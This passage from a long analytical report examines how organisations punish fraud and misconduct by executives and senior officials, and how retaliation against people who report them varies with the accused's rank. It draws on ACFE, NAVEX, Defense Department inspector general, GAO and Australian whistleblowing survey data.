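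Penalties are much harsher in ACFE's survey, which favours large frauds, than in NAVEX's figures, which include minor breaches. Organisations in ACFE's survey dismissed 68% of the culprits, while 8% resigned by agreement or on demand, 8% reached a settlement, 9% had already left and 4% received no punishment. Some culprits fell into more than one group.

Organisations referred 54% of the frauds to law enforcement, down from 69% in ACFE's 2008 edition, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction. Multiplying the two suggests that about 39% of the frauds ended in a conviction. That probably overstates how often fraudsters are convicted, because 17% of the examiners work in law enforcement, and their cases had by definition reached the authorities. Excluding their cases, organisations referred only about 45% of the frauds, assuming examiners of every kind were equally likely to answer the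 question about referrals.

Among organisations that did not refer a case, 51% thought internal discipline was enough, 35% feared bad publicity and 20% had reached a private settlement. ACFE does not break these reasons down by the culprit's rank. Fear of publicity probably matters more when the culprit runs the organisation, because the story is bigger and the directors may have to explain why they appointed that person.

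### Leniency or ownership

ACFE does give the rank of the culprit for two outcomes:

| Perpetrator | Dismissed | Received no punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 52% | 12% |

The survey includes several hundred cases involving owners and executives, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The harm would justify the opposite pattern, since frauds by owners and executives cost far more.

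ACFE puts owners and executives in one category, and a company can hardly dismiss its owner, so leniency may not be the only reason people in this category keep their jobs. Directors may be lenient because they like an executive, need the executive's contacts, or worry about what the executive would say in public after a dismissal.

A rough calculation shows how many owners it would take to produce the gap. Suppose that organisations never dismiss owners, and dismiss hired executives exactly as often as managers. If x is the share of owners in the category, then:

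68% × (1 − x) = 52%

so x is about 24%. Explaining the gap in the second column takes even fewer owners. If every owner escapes punishment and only 2% of hired executives do, x is about 10%. **If about a quarter of the people in ACFE's category own the business, ownership could explain both gaps without any leniency towards hired executives.**

ACFE does not report the real share. Owners who run the business are mostly in private companies, which account for 46% of the cases where the examiner gave the type of organisation. If the same proportion of owner and executive cases come from private companies, about half of those private-company cases would have to involve an owner. That share is high but possible, because a small firm may have no executives apart from its owners, and 22% of the cases came from organisations with fewer than 100 employees.

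However, the assumption that owners never lose their jobs is probably too strong. ACFE counts only frauds against the organisation itself, and a sole owner who takes money out of the business is mostly taking their own. The typical owner in the survey therefore probably had partners or outside investors to defraud. Partners and investors can sometimes force an owner out. The more often they do, the less of the gap ownership can explain, and the more likely it is that hired executives are also treated leniently.

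Resignations complicate the first column further. A board that wants a chief executive gone will often negotiate a departure, which an examiner may record as a resignation or a settlement. ACFE doesn't split those outcomes by rank, but 36% of owners and executives were neither dismissed nor unpunished, compared with 30% of managers and 23% of employees. Some of that 36% lost their jobs without being recorded as dismissed. A resignation may be as good as a dismissal for a company that mainly wants to stop the fraud, but not for the person who reported it and sees the culprit leave with a payment and a polite announcement. Colleagues who watch this happen may decide that reporting is not worth the risk.

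Twelve percent of owners and executives received no punishment. Ownership probably explains much of that figure and leniency some of it, but the published data don't show how much each contributes. Resignations don't explain it, because ACFE lists forced resignation as a punishment.

If organisations dismiss owners less often than hired executives, the dismissal rate for hired executives must be above 52%, and if they are no harder on executives than on managers, it is at most 68%. So once an investigation has established that a hired executive, such as a chief executive, committed fraud, the chance of formal dismissal is probably between 52% and 68%, and the chance that the executive leaves one way or another is higher. A founder who controls most of the votes is closer to the owners in ACFE's category, because they can usually replace the directors who would decide whether to dismiss them.

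## Government figures on complaints against senior officials

Unlike NAVEX's corporate data, figures from some government watchdogs count complaints against senior officials separately. In one six-month period, the US Defense Department's inspector general conducted or oversaw 90 investigations of senior officials, compared with 410 complaints, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Investigators probably upheld between 17 and 32 of those cases. The Integrity Committee, which hears complaints against inspectors general themselves, received 16,245 complaints in four and a half years and completed 15 investigations. Its figures come from *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

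| Body and period | Complaints | Investigations | Upheld | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, senior officials, six months | 410 | 90 (22% of complaints) | 17 to 32 (19% to 36% of investigations) | Not given |
| Defense Department, cases its inspector general ran itself, April to September 2025 | Not given | 16 | 3 (19% of investigations) | None by the end of the period |
| Integrity Committee, October 2020 to March 2025 | 16,245 | 15 (0.09% of complaints) | Not given | Not given |

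### Generals, admirals and senior civilians

The Defense Department's inspector general runs a hotline that sorts complaints partly by the rank of the accused. According to DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* for mid-2022, staff had to refer allegations of senior official misconduct within three days, a priority second only to emergencies such as threats to life. (DoD OIG is the inspector general's office. The department now calls itself the Department of War, so newer documents say DoW OIG.)

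The most complete Defense Department figures cover 410 complaints and 90 investigations, but the number of cases upheld has to be partly inferred. Investigators upheld eight of 20 Air Force cases (40%) and apparently nine of 31 Army cases (29%). The Air Force had the highest rate, so investigators can have upheld at most 15 of the other 39 cases. That gives a total of 17 to 32 upheld cases, or 4% to 8% of the complaints. These percentages are approximate because some of the investigations must have begun with complaints from an earlier period.

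It's hard to say whether complaints about other staff are more likely to be investigated. DoW OIG (2026) reports that the hotline received 22,341 contacts and referred 9,609 cases for action, or 43%. *Pentagon recovered millions from contractors using tip line, report shows* (Air Force Times, 2022) covers an earlier report in which the hotline also opened cases for fewer than half of complaints. Both shares are about twice the 22% for senior officials, but the hotline opens a case when it sends a complaint to someone who might act on it, and that person may decide not to investigate. The hotline's totals also include complaints about senior officials.

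The share of senior officials found at fault is another measure of the system. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, the inspector general's office said that about 2% of the department's senior officials had misconduct cases upheld against them in fiscal year 2017, GantNews reported. If the risk were the same every year and didn't depend on earlier cases, about one in ten would have an upheld case within five years. That is far from total immunity, though nobody knows what share of senior officials committed misconduct.

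The examples in the press mostly involve personal misconduct. Marine Corps Times' *DoD inspector general investigating fewer allegations of senior official misconduct* (2018) describes an Army two-star general who sent flirtatious messages to an enlisted soldier's spouse, a Marine brigadier general whose aide ran private errands, and an Air Force executive who arranged official travel for personal benefit. Messages and travel records can prove such misconduct but would rarely prove that a general misled Congress about whether a weapon worked.

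Investigations are also slow. The average one took 235 days in 2015 and 472 days in 2017, according to the same testimony. NAVEX's corporate median, which covers reports of every kind, is 28 days. A reporter who works for the accused may have to keep doing so for more than a year before there is a finding.

### Whether higher rank means fewer upheld cases

DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) is detailed enough to compare outcomes by rank. Between April and September 2025, the office itself completed 16 administrative investigations, which cover breaches of rules, not crimes. Three concerned misconduct by senior officials, nine concerned retaliation against people who had reported misconduct (which the department calls "reprisal"), and four concerned "restriction", which means stopping a member of the armed forces from talking to Congress or an inspector general.

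Sorting the 16 cases by the most senior person accused gives:

| Most senior person accused | Investigations | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| General, admiral or member of the Senior Executive Service (top civilian managers) | 7 | 0 |
| Colonel or Navy captain | 3 | 2 |
| Anyone else, including contractors | 6 | 1 |

The investigators upheld none of the cases against the seven most senior people and three, or a third, of the cases against everyone else. This would be expected if rank protected people, but the numbers are tiny. Even if rank made no difference, all three upheld cases would fall outside the top group about 15% of the time.

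The cases also differed in how easy they were to prove. In one upheld case, the evidence was a letter in which a Navy captain forbade a lieutenant commander to communicate with "other entities" about certain matters, with no exception for Congress or an inspector general. One of the rejected cases depended on a rear admiral's motive for referring a Navy captain for punishment. The captain had complained that the Navy misrepresented why a candidate for its SEAL special forces died.

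The number of substantiated criminal cases against senior people depends heavily on how the office defines "substantiated". It counts a criminal case as substantiated only after a conviction and sentence. The office's criminal investigators listed six closed cases involving colonels, Navy captains, senior civilians or people above them, and counted one as substantiated. In that case, a court sentenced Robert Burke, a retired admiral, to six years in prison for steering a contract to a company in exchange for a future job. In another case, investigators found possible administrative misconduct by two civilians and referred it for further investigation, but the case still counts as "not substantiated".

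The office leaves nearly all of these investigations to inspectors from the accused's own service or agency. From October 2022 to March 2023, it completed six investigations of senior officials, retaliation and restriction, and oversaw another 182 (about 97% of the total) run by the armed services and defence agencies, according to DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2023). The office reviews their work for quality and impartiality, which gives some protection, but its reviewers see only the evidence that the first investigator chose to collect.

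The newest count, from DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), is 15 investigations concluded between October 2025 and March 2026, which is similar to the count for mid-2025.

### Complaints against the watchdogs

An inspector general accused of misusing the job poses the same problem as an accused chief executive, because the person who would normally investigate is the accused. Congress assigned these cases to the Integrity Committee, a panel mostly of other inspectors general, with one member each from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. The committee handles non-criminal allegations against inspectors general and their senior staff, and against the two top officials of the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

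The committee loses nearly all complaints at the first step:

| Stage, October 2020 to March 2025 | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 16,245 | |
| Cases opened for review | 460 | 2.8% |
| Investigations completed | 15 | 3.3% |

Many of the missing complaints were probably not about inspectors general. The committee's parent council has 74 member offices, so 16,245 complaints would be about 49 per office per year, which is a lot for the handful of senior people in each. People angry with another part of the government may well write to any office that promises to look into misconduct.

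Nobody can check this from the published figures, because one person decides which complaints go forward. The committee's standards require a lawyer to review any complaint that this programme manager considers frivolous. GAO found that the lawyers had not done so since January 2021, when the committee's chair left the decision to the manager alone. The rejected complaints sit in an email subfolder. **If only 1% of the 15,785 complaints that went no further had merit, the committee lost about 158 good ones, a third as many as it reviewed.**

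GAO did not estimate how many of these decisions were wrong, because it drew its random sample of 79 from cases the committee had opened. A lawyer could make a rough estimate by reading 300 randomly chosen rejected complaints. If none had merit, the committee could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all rejected complaints did.

The second drop, from 460 cases to 15 investigations, is easier to explain. The Justice Department handles allegations of crime, and the Office of Special Counsel handles those about banned employment practices, including retaliation. The committee can also ask the accused for a written response and close the case if the response satisfies it. Somebody therefore looked into more than 15 of the cases.

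Money and other offices' willingness to help also limit the number of investigations. The committee has no investigators of its own, so it asks another inspector general's office to do the work. Its officials told GAO that they struggled to find offices that were willing to take such cases and make them a priority. The committee spent $1.2 million on investigations in 2023. At its average of about three completed investigations a year, that is roughly $360,000 each, although some of the money must have gone to cases that were still open. That expense gives the committee a reason to be selective about what it investigates, even if it has no wish to protect anyone.

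### How the committee's investigations ended

GAO examined five of the 15 completed investigations in detail. It chose them to include different kinds of office and both upheld and rejected allegations, so they are not a representative sample.

The law gives the committee 150 days to finish an investigation. If an investigation takes longer, the committee has to report regularly to Congress. The five investigations took between 427 and 1,246 days. The investigating offices failed to send the committee 37 of the 90 monthly progress reports that were due. Committee officials said they could not force the offices to report.

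Delay seems to have helped one of the accused. The investigators concluded that this official had not been candid with them, but the committee attributed that to the four years between the events and the investigation, and rejected the allegation. That may have been fair, since people forget things, but a slow process can weaken a case even when nobody obstructs it.

In a second investigation, the investigators thought it more likely than not that an official had abused authority and behaved inappropriately. The committee, a panel of inspectors general, rejected both allegations. It was entitled to disagree with the investigators, because it makes the final decision. But it had ruled in favour of a fellow member of the profession, and because its final report gave no reason, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was justified.

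The conclusions differed in two more of the five, though less seriously. In one case, the committee treated a partly upheld allegation as fully upheld. In the other, it agreed that one allegation was true but did not mention three others that the investigators had examined and rejected. The committee's lawyer told GAO that the committee had recently decided to ask investigators not to say whether allegations are true. That would remove the contradictions from future reports but also hide any case in which the committee overruled the investigators, who had interviewed the witnesses. GAO recommended that the committee explain such disagreements instead, and the parent council accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

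### Why so few complaints lead to a finding

When few complaints are upheld, it can mean that most complaints are weak or sent to the wrong place, that investigators set a high bar for opening a case, or that they protect powerful people. More than one of these can be true at once, and the share of complaints upheld doesn't show which.

In 2018 the Defense Department's inspector general reported fewer full investigations of senior officials and a higher substantiation rate. The office attributed both changes to a more thorough intake process that quickly dealt with complaints that did not warrant investigation. Marine Corps Times pointed out that the office had not explained how it decides which complaints warrant investigation.

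A higher substantiation rate sounds like evidence that the new process worked, but it would probably have risen even if the office had started discarding good complaints. Suppose an office receives 400 complaints, of which 40 are true, and always reaches the right answer when it investigates:

| Intake process | Investigated | Upheld | Substantiation rate | True complaints discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
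| Loose | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0 |
| Strict, discards only false complaints | 80 | 40 | 50% | 0 |
| Strict, also discards some true ones | 80 | 30 | 38% | 10 |

The rate rises under both strict processes, although one of them loses a quarter of the true complaints. The number upheld is more informative. If the volume and quality of complaints stay about the same, a good filter leaves that number unchanged and a bad one reduces it. **A rising substantiation rate is reassuring only if the office still upholds about as many complaints as before.**

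The number of complaints upheld cannot show whether the discarded ones were disproportionately about powerful people. To find out, independent reviewers would have to reread the rejected complaints separately for each rank, as they would at a company. If the good complaints they found were mainly about the most senior people, protection of those people would be a likelier explanation than poor judgement or too few investigators.

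Another useful measure is how often a superior or a committee overrules the investigators, and in whose favour. Honest reviewers should sometimes find that investigators were too lenient, and sometimes that they were too harsh. Both outright reversals in GAO's five cases favoured the accused, but two are too few to establish a pattern.

Misdirected complaints probably explain most of the Integrity Committee's first loss, and cost and referrals probably explain much of the second. The evidence on the Defense Department is more ambiguous. It investigates a fair share of complaints about senior officials and upholds a fair share of those it investigates, which is hard to reconcile with a system that simply protects its leaders. But seven investigations in half a year are too few to rule out that it protects a few people at the very top.

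### Punishment, and what happens to reporters

Neither body can punish anyone. The Integrity Committee sends its findings to whoever appointed the accused, which is the president for some inspectors general and their agency's head for others. The Defense Department's inspector general sends recommendations to the accused's service or agency.

These recommendations can take a long time to produce a result. DoD OIG's report for mid-2025 gives the status of six upheld cases of retaliation or restriction, three of them from earlier periods. Five were still awaiting a decision. The sixth concerned a unit of the Georgia Army National Guard, and the general responsible closed it without action against the accused. The six cases do not include older ones that the services had already settled.

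Misconduct can be punished even when prosecutors decline a case. According to the inspector general's report for mid-2022, a senior civilian and an Air Force colonel set up secret programmes that, unknown to them, concealed someone else's fraud. The civilian also used the position to get a job for an adult child. The Justice Department declined to prosecute either, but the Air Force took administrative action.

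Retaliation complaints are common and rarely upheld. Retaliation and restriction make up 15% of the allegations in the Defense Department hotline's newest figures. In the period that Air Force Times covered, the department closed more than 3,000 hotline cases of all kinds and found retaliation against a whistleblower in 10 of them. Two of those 10 involved the same Air Force major, who had threatened two captains with weak performance evaluations. In mid-2025 the inspector general upheld one of nine retaliation cases, or 11%, not far from the 16% of retaliation reports that NAVEX's customers uphold. That case was against Honeywell, a contractor that had told a subcontractor to remove someone from security guard work for reporting neglected duties and falsified time records, among other things.

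Some complaints end in a settlement and never reach a finding. In the six months to March 2019, the office's mediation team helped resolve 36 complaints, according to DoD OIG (2019). A reporter who gets a job back through mediation may be better off than one who waits more than a year to win, but the settled complaint is not counted as upheld.

The Government Accountability Office took a different approach in a 2018 review of the Department of Veterans Affairs. It found that the department disciplined employees who had reported misconduct at a much higher rate than their colleagues, and did not consistently hold senior officials accountable for misconduct. This comparison includes people who never complained of retaliation. It does not prove retaliation in every case, because some employees who already expect to be disciplined may report misconduct in the hope that it will protect them.

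A large company could make the same comparison from its personnel records. It would need to count poor appraisals, missed promotions and departures as well as formal discipline, because a manager who wants to punish an employee for making a report will often choose a less conspicuous penalty.

### What carries over to companies

The Defense Department's investigators have advantages that a corporate compliance officer usually lacks. They can subpoena documents from contractors and banks, they report to Congress twice a year, and the generals they investigate do not set the inspector general's salary. DoD OIG reported that the department did not try to interfere with its work in mid-2025.

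However, an inspector general may be safe from the officials under investigation and still depend on the person who appointed them. President Trump fired at least 17 inspectors general in 2025, according to *Weakening the watchdogs* by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal government. Afterwards, more than 70% of the inspector general posts that need Senate confirmation were vacant, compared with 32% when Trump took office. The Partnership's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that inspectors general in Cabinet departments were completing fewer audits and investigations.

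Government substantiation rates don't transfer directly to companies. Anyone can write to a public hotline, while most corporate tips come from employees who know whom they are accusing. A company should therefore receive fewer misdirected complaints, and if it investigates honestly, it should uphold more than the Defense Department's 4% to 8%. A company whose investigators answer to the accused could easily uphold a smaller share. The type of misconduct also matters, because a record of catching generals who misuse their aides is weak evidence about whether a company would catch a chief executive who hides a safety problem.

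The Integrity Committee is probably the closer model for a complaint against a chief executive. Its members judge people in their own profession, and a company's directors are often current or former executives. The committee borrows investigators, much as a board hires a law firm, and its findings go to whoever appointed the accused, which in a company is the board. A board could avoid several of the committee's problems by having a second person read every complaint that someone wants to dismiss, setting a deadline for the law firm, and recording its reasons when it rejects the firm's conclusion.

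The heads of United Nations agencies are in much the same position as a chief executive, because their own staff would normally investigate them. In its 2018 review of whistleblower policies, the UN's Joint Inspection Unit recommended that the agencies' governing bodies make sure agency policies specify how to report and investigate allegations against the head, for instance through an independent oversight committee. A company's board could adopt the same rule for allegations against the chief executive.

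## How retaliation varies with the rank of the accused

People who report a senior manager are about twice as likely to say they suffered retaliation as people who report an ordinary colleague (37% versus 18% in a 2013 US survey). Two large Australian studies found a similar pattern, which remained after the researchers accounted for how serious the misconduct was. But much of the increase already appears when the accused is a supervisor rather than a colleague, and none of these comparisons separates chief executives from other senior people.

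### Why organisations uphold so few retaliation complaints

The retaliation rate can differ greatly from the share of retaliation complaints that investigators uphold. Suppose 1,000 people report misconduct and 200 of them suffer retaliation. Thirty of those 200 complain of retaliation, and so do 20 other people whose troubles at work had another cause. Investigators uphold eight of the 50 complaints, all from people who did suffer retaliation. The retaliation rate is 20% and investigators uphold 16% of complaints, but only 4% of the people who suffered retaliation get a finding in their favour.

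The 16% is the only real figure among these numbers. It is the share of retaliation reports that NAVEX's customers upheld in 2025, down from 18% the year before. The median for all reports was 44%, but discrimination reports are a better comparison because those claims also depend on a manager's motive. Their pooled rate was 32%, twice the rate for retaliation.

The low rate could mean that retaliation is hard to prove, that many complaints are unfounded, or that organisations investigate them badly. There is good evidence that retaliation is hard to prove. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), with chapters by Rodney Smith, A. J. Brown and Jane Olsen, reports a survey of whistleblowers. Of those who suffered any harm, 64% described threats, intimidation or harassment, 44% said someone had undermined their authority, 43% said their work came under heavier scrutiny, and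 only 8% lost their jobs. They listed an average of 6.7 kinds of harm each.

Retaliation is hard to prove when a manager stops inviting someone to meetings, because there is no record like a dismissal letter and the manager can usually give another reason. Smith and Brown concluded that reprisals would very rarely meet the threshold for criminal liability, although a company's investigator can use a lower standard of proof.

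Most of the mistreatment described by people who report wrongdoing is probably real, because managers and compliance staff, who have less reason to exaggerate, also describe it. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) presents a survey of 17,778 people at 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, 42% said management or colleagues treated them badly. Managers and compliance staff, describing cases that other people had reported, said the same of 34% of those reporters. Some complaints must still be unfounded. An employee who expects to be dismissed may make a report first and call the dismissal retaliation, and others may honestly misread an ordinary setback.

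There is less evidence that retaliation claims are investigated poorly. NAVEX urges boards to ensure that these claims are investigated with appropriate rigour. Its customers took a median of 35 days to close them, a week longer than for reports overall, so they don't seem to be rushing. In the Australian survey, however, managers and compliance staff rated investigators as less competent at handling personal and workplace grievances than at handling wrongdoing that affects the public. A retaliation complaint usually looks like a grievance because it concerns one person's appraisal, duties or pay.

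Organisations uphold only 16% of retaliation complaints, probably in large part because retaliation is hard to prove. But discrimination is also hard to prove, and organisations uphold complaints about it twice as often, so difficulty of proof is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most retaliation complaints accuse a manager, so the accused's power over witnesses may also be part of the reason.

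Since July 2019, an Australian company employee who seeks compensation has only had to point to evidence that suggests a reasonable possibility of retaliation. The company then has to prove otherwise. Internal investigators could adopt the same rule to make retaliation easier to establish.

### Why retaliation rates differ so much between surveys

In the newest US figures, for 2023, 49% of people who reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025). That is more than double the share ten years earlier. Across 42 countries, the share was 46%, the same as in 2020, according to an article by Jaeger on the organisation's global survey.

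| Survey | What reporters described | Share of reporters |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | Retaliation | 21% |
| United States, published 2018 | Retaliation | 44% |
| United States, 2023 | Retaliation | 49% |
| 42 countries, published 2023 | Retaliation | 46% |
| Australian public sector, published 2008 | Bad treatment by management or colleagues | 22% |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2017–18 | Bad treatment by management or colleagues | 42% |
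| Australia and New Zealand, 2017–18 | At least one bad consequence, including stress | 82% |

The last two rows come from the same survey, in which twice as many reporters described some bad consequence as said anyone had treated them badly. Stress and isolation were common, while formal penalties such as dismissal were much less so. Asking about "negative consequences" will therefore produce a far higher rate than asking about punishment, even among the same people.

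The jump in the US figures is harder to explain. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) presented it as a doubling of retaliation. Retaliation may have doubled, but a change in who answered or how the question was worded could also have produced the jump. The organisation's other figures from this period also differ between reports. In 2018 it said that 69% of employees had reported the misconduct they saw, while its later trend report gives 75% for 2017. The trend report covers only for-profit companies, which may account for the difference.

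Comparisons of retaliation rates, like those of reporting rates, are more reliable within a single survey than across surveys. The US series therefore does not establish that the risk of retaliation for reporting doubled.

### The rates by rank

Two surveys can be used to compare how people who reported wrongdoing were treated across four ranks of the accused. The Ethics Research Center gives the share of US reporters in 2013 who said they suffered retaliation. Brown's survey asked how well management had treated the reporter, from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well), with 3 meaning neither.

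| Who committed the misconduct | US reporters who suffered retaliation | Treatment score, from reporters | Treatment score, from managers and compliance staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-manager | 18% | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Supervisor or frontline manager | 30% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Middle manager | 35% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Senior manager | 37% | 2.2 | 2.4 |

All three columns get worse with each step up in rank. The Australian scores come from 3,735 reporters and 489 managers and compliance staff, and the two groups agreed closely. Their agreement suggests that the difference between ranks isn't only due to reporters' readiness to see a missed promotion as revenge when they believe an executive is corrupt. If it were, people who only handled or knew about the case should have seen a much smaller difference.

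Judging by the survey's other figures, the US percentages are probably based on about 700 people who reported a non-manager and 370 who reported a senior manager. If so, the true gap between the two groups' retaliation rates is likely between 13 and 25 percentage points, based on a simple calculation that ignores the survey's weighting. The two-point difference between middle and senior managers could easily be chance.

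**In both surveys, more than half of the total increase in retaliation occurs between accusing a non-manager and accusing a supervisor.** In the US data, that step accounts for 12 of the 19 points. One explanation is that retaliation mostly requires power over the reporter's daily work, which a supervisor already has. A senior manager can do more damage, but may be too remote to get involved in a junior employee's shifts or appraisal. Another explanation is that the "senior manager" category is too broad to show a steeper rise at the very top.

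The Center gives an overall US retaliation rate of 21%, but its rates by rank average about 27% when weighted by the likely number of reporters in each group. Its rates by how widespread the misconduct was are all above 21%, which is impossible if they cover the same people as the overall rate. These breakdowns must leave out some reporters who had a low rate of retaliation, perhaps those who could not say who was responsible. The ranks can still be compared with each other, but the 37% can't be compared with the overall 21%.

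### Whether the gravity of the misconduct explains the gap

Senior managers may commit more serious misconduct, and people may retaliate harder when they have more to lose. If so, rank might have no effect of its own. The US comparison does not control for the seriousness of the misconduct, which could matter because retaliation in the same survey rose from 22% when one person was responsible to 33% when the misconduct was company-wide, and from 20% for a single incident to 32% for an ongoing problem.

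Neither how widespread the misconduct was nor how long it lasted can alone explain the whole difference between ranks, though. Even if non-managers' misconduct were always isolated and senior managers' always company-wide, that would explain a gap of only 11 points (22% to 33%), while the actual gap is 19 points (18% to 37%). Duration could explain at most 12 points. The two factors together, or the seriousness of each offence, might still explain more.

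The Australian studies deal with this problem better. The earlier one used answers from 496 public employees who had reported wrongdoing of public interest, and estimated how each of several factors was related to bad treatment by management when the others stayed the same:

| Factor | Odds ratio for bad treatment by management |
|---|---|
| The investigation went outside the organisation | 4.65 |
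| The investigation did not improve matters | 4.11 |
| The wrongdoing was directed at the reporter | 3.52 |
| At least one wrongdoer was senior to the reporter | 2.72 |
| The wrongdoing was more serious | 1.80 |
| The wrongdoing was more frequent | 1.48 |

The odds ratio is the odds of bad treatment when a factor is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For rank, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.51 to 4.88, so the effect could be fairly small or very large, but is unlikely to be zero. The US rates of 18% and 37%, which don't control for other factors, imply an odds ratio of about 2.7, close to the estimate for rank. The match is partly luck, because the two studies measured different things.

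An odds ratio of 2.72 means that the odds of bad treatment, rather than the risk, are 2.72 times higher. If a reporter's risk were 5% after accusing someone of equal or lower rank, it would be about 13% after accusing a superior, with a range of 7% to 20% based on the confidence interval. The risk would be about 37% if the investigation also failed to improve matters.

An executive's rank directly increases the risk that someone who reports them will be mistreated. It may also increase that risk indirectly, by making the investigation more likely to fail. The study counted the harm from a failed investigation separately, so 2.72 could understate the full effect of rank. The figure for outside investigations is harder to interpret because, as Brown and Olsen point out, many people go outside after their employer has already mistreated them.

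In the later, larger study, the wrongdoer's seniority was the factor most strongly related to bad treatment by management among 2,373 reporters, with a coefficient of 0.25. The coefficient was 0.27 in the cases that 675 managers and compliance staff described. On the usual reading of such coefficients, each standard deviation increase in the wrongdoer's seniority went with treatment about a quarter of a standard deviation worse. The researchers held constant the seriousness of the wrongdoing, the number of people involved, the number who reported it, and whether reporting was part of the person's job. Seriousness had a coefficient of only 0.10 among reporters and 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance, among managers and compliance staff.

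Nearly half of the reports combined a matter of public interest with a personal grievance, such as fraud by a manager who also bullied the reporter. These mixed reports were more likely to involve a manager (82%, against 51% of purely public-interest reports), and managers and compliance staff saw the reporter treated badly in 54% of them. An organisation may treat the whole report as a personal quarrel and send it to the wrong investigator. The US survey did not account for mixed reports, but these researchers did, and seniority still mattered.

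Colleagues' behavior is another reason to believe that power is involved. In both Australian studies, the wrongdoer's rank had no detectable effect on how colleagues treated the reporter. If rank merely indicated that a case was serious or divisive, colleagues should also have treated people who reported senior wrongdoers worse. In the earlier study, seriousness raised the odds of bad treatment by colleagues about three and a half times.

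Even so, the factors in the later study together explained only about a quarter of the variation in how management treated reporters. Most of the variation comes from other things, such as the people involved or the organisation's habits.

### How much the reporter's own rank matters

It would be natural to expect senior reporters to be safer. The US survey found hardly any difference:

| Rank of the reporter | Suffered retaliation |
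|---|---|
| Senior leader | 22% |
| Middle manager | 17% |
| Supervisor | 24% |
| Non-manager | 22% |

The form of retaliation varied more than the rate. Among reporters who suffered retaliation, 52% of senior leaders said the company had relocated or reassigned them, compared with 26% of non-managers. Senior leaders were also far more likely to say they were harassed at home (52% against 9%). The percentages for senior leaders must come from a small group, since few reporters are senior leaders and only about a fifth of those suffered retaliation.

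Other surveys give conflicting results on which reporters fare worse. In Brown's survey, ordinary employees described worse treatment than managers and compliance staff did. EY found that four in ten board members had faced retaliation themselves or witnessed bad consequences for a reporter, against 16% of employees. But directors hear about cases from the whole company, so the EY figures don't show that directors face more retaliation.

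These results are also consistent with seniority protecting the person who reports. Senior employees probably report other senior people more often, since they see more of their work. If so, the added risk of accusing someone senior could cancel out the protection of their own rank. Suppose a junior employee has a 15% risk of retaliation when reporting a colleague and a 40% risk when reporting an executive, while a senior employee's risks are 10% and 30%. If executives are the accused in a fifth of junior employees' reports and half of senior employees' reports, both groups have an overall retaliation rate of 20%, even though seniority reduces the risk in both kinds of case.

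None of the three rank studies separates the two completely:

| Study | Controls for gravity | Controls for the reporter's rank |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | No | No |
| Australian public sector, 2008 | Yes, seriousness and frequency | Partly, by asking whether the wrongdoer was senior to the reporter |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2019 | Yes, seriousness and number of people involved | No, only for whether reporting was part of the job |

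The 2008 measure has an advantage for reports about a chief executive, because the chief executive outranks every employee who could make one. But the measure treats an accusation against a supervisor the same as one against the head of the agency.

Research on US federal employees supports the view that a whistleblower's personal status gives little protection from retaliation. According to Brown and Olsen, a 1999 analysis by Miceli and colleagues found that, among federal employees who had reported wrongdoing, those who suffered retaliation did not reliably differ from the rest in age, pay or length of service. They had less support from managers, were more likely to have gone outside the organisation, and had usually reported something more serious. *A Word to the Wise*, by Miceli, Near and Dworkin, reports that Australian rates of wrongdoing and whistleblowing are very similar to those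 in surveys by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals.

Gender is a possible exception. INFORMS, which publishes the journal *Organization Science*, reports that women perceived more retaliation than men in a study by Rehg, Miceli, Near and Van Scotter (2008). Brown and Olsen describe research at a large military base in which gender was the only predictor of reprisals, so an effect of rank may not appear everywhere. Research discussed in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, found that women in power were more likely than men in power to face retaliation for raising ethical concerns. If seniority protects women less than it protects men, averages by rank will hide the difference.

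Sally McDow, a divisional head of compliance at a large Australian energy company, told superiors that other managers had asked her to falsify audit findings about environmental and other risks. By her account in *Clean as a whistle*, the company gave several of the people implicated important roles in the investigation, and the board declined to get further involved. Outside experts later confirmed most of her allegations. The company dismissed her and settled her legal claim in 2017, after 18 months. Her case shows that a senior compliance job may not protect the person who holds it when the people above her are involved, though one case can't show how often this happens.

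### Who retaliates, and whether reporters can predict it

Most retaliation comes from managers. In the 2008 Australian study, whistleblowers who had suffered deliberate harm named those mainly responsible, and could name more than one:

- senior managers, 74%;
- supervisors, 53%;
- chief executives, 31%;
- colleagues at the same level, 25%.

The figure for chief executives represents only about 30 people, all in government agencies, and it doesn't show whether the chief executive was the person they had originally accused. Still, it is evidence that the head of an organisation may join in retaliation even when someone lower down committed the misconduct. In about three-quarters of the cases in which colleagues retaliated, managers did too. Smith and Brown suggest that colleagues may need managers' open or tacit permission to retaliate.

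People who report are poor judges of this risk. The researchers asked 213 reporters how much support they had expected from colleagues and from management, and how each had then treated them. Those who expected support from colleagues tended to get it, with a correlation of 0.375. For management, the correlation was 0.04, effectively zero. Employees see their colleagues every day, but may not know which managers were involved in the misconduct or had already decided to tolerate it. The respondents were asked about their expectations afterward, so those whom management had treated badly may have misremembered what they expected.

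An employee's confidence that an executive will react reasonably is therefore weak evidence that reporting is safe. Asking staff whether they feel protected is also of limited use to a company, because most of them have never tested that protection.

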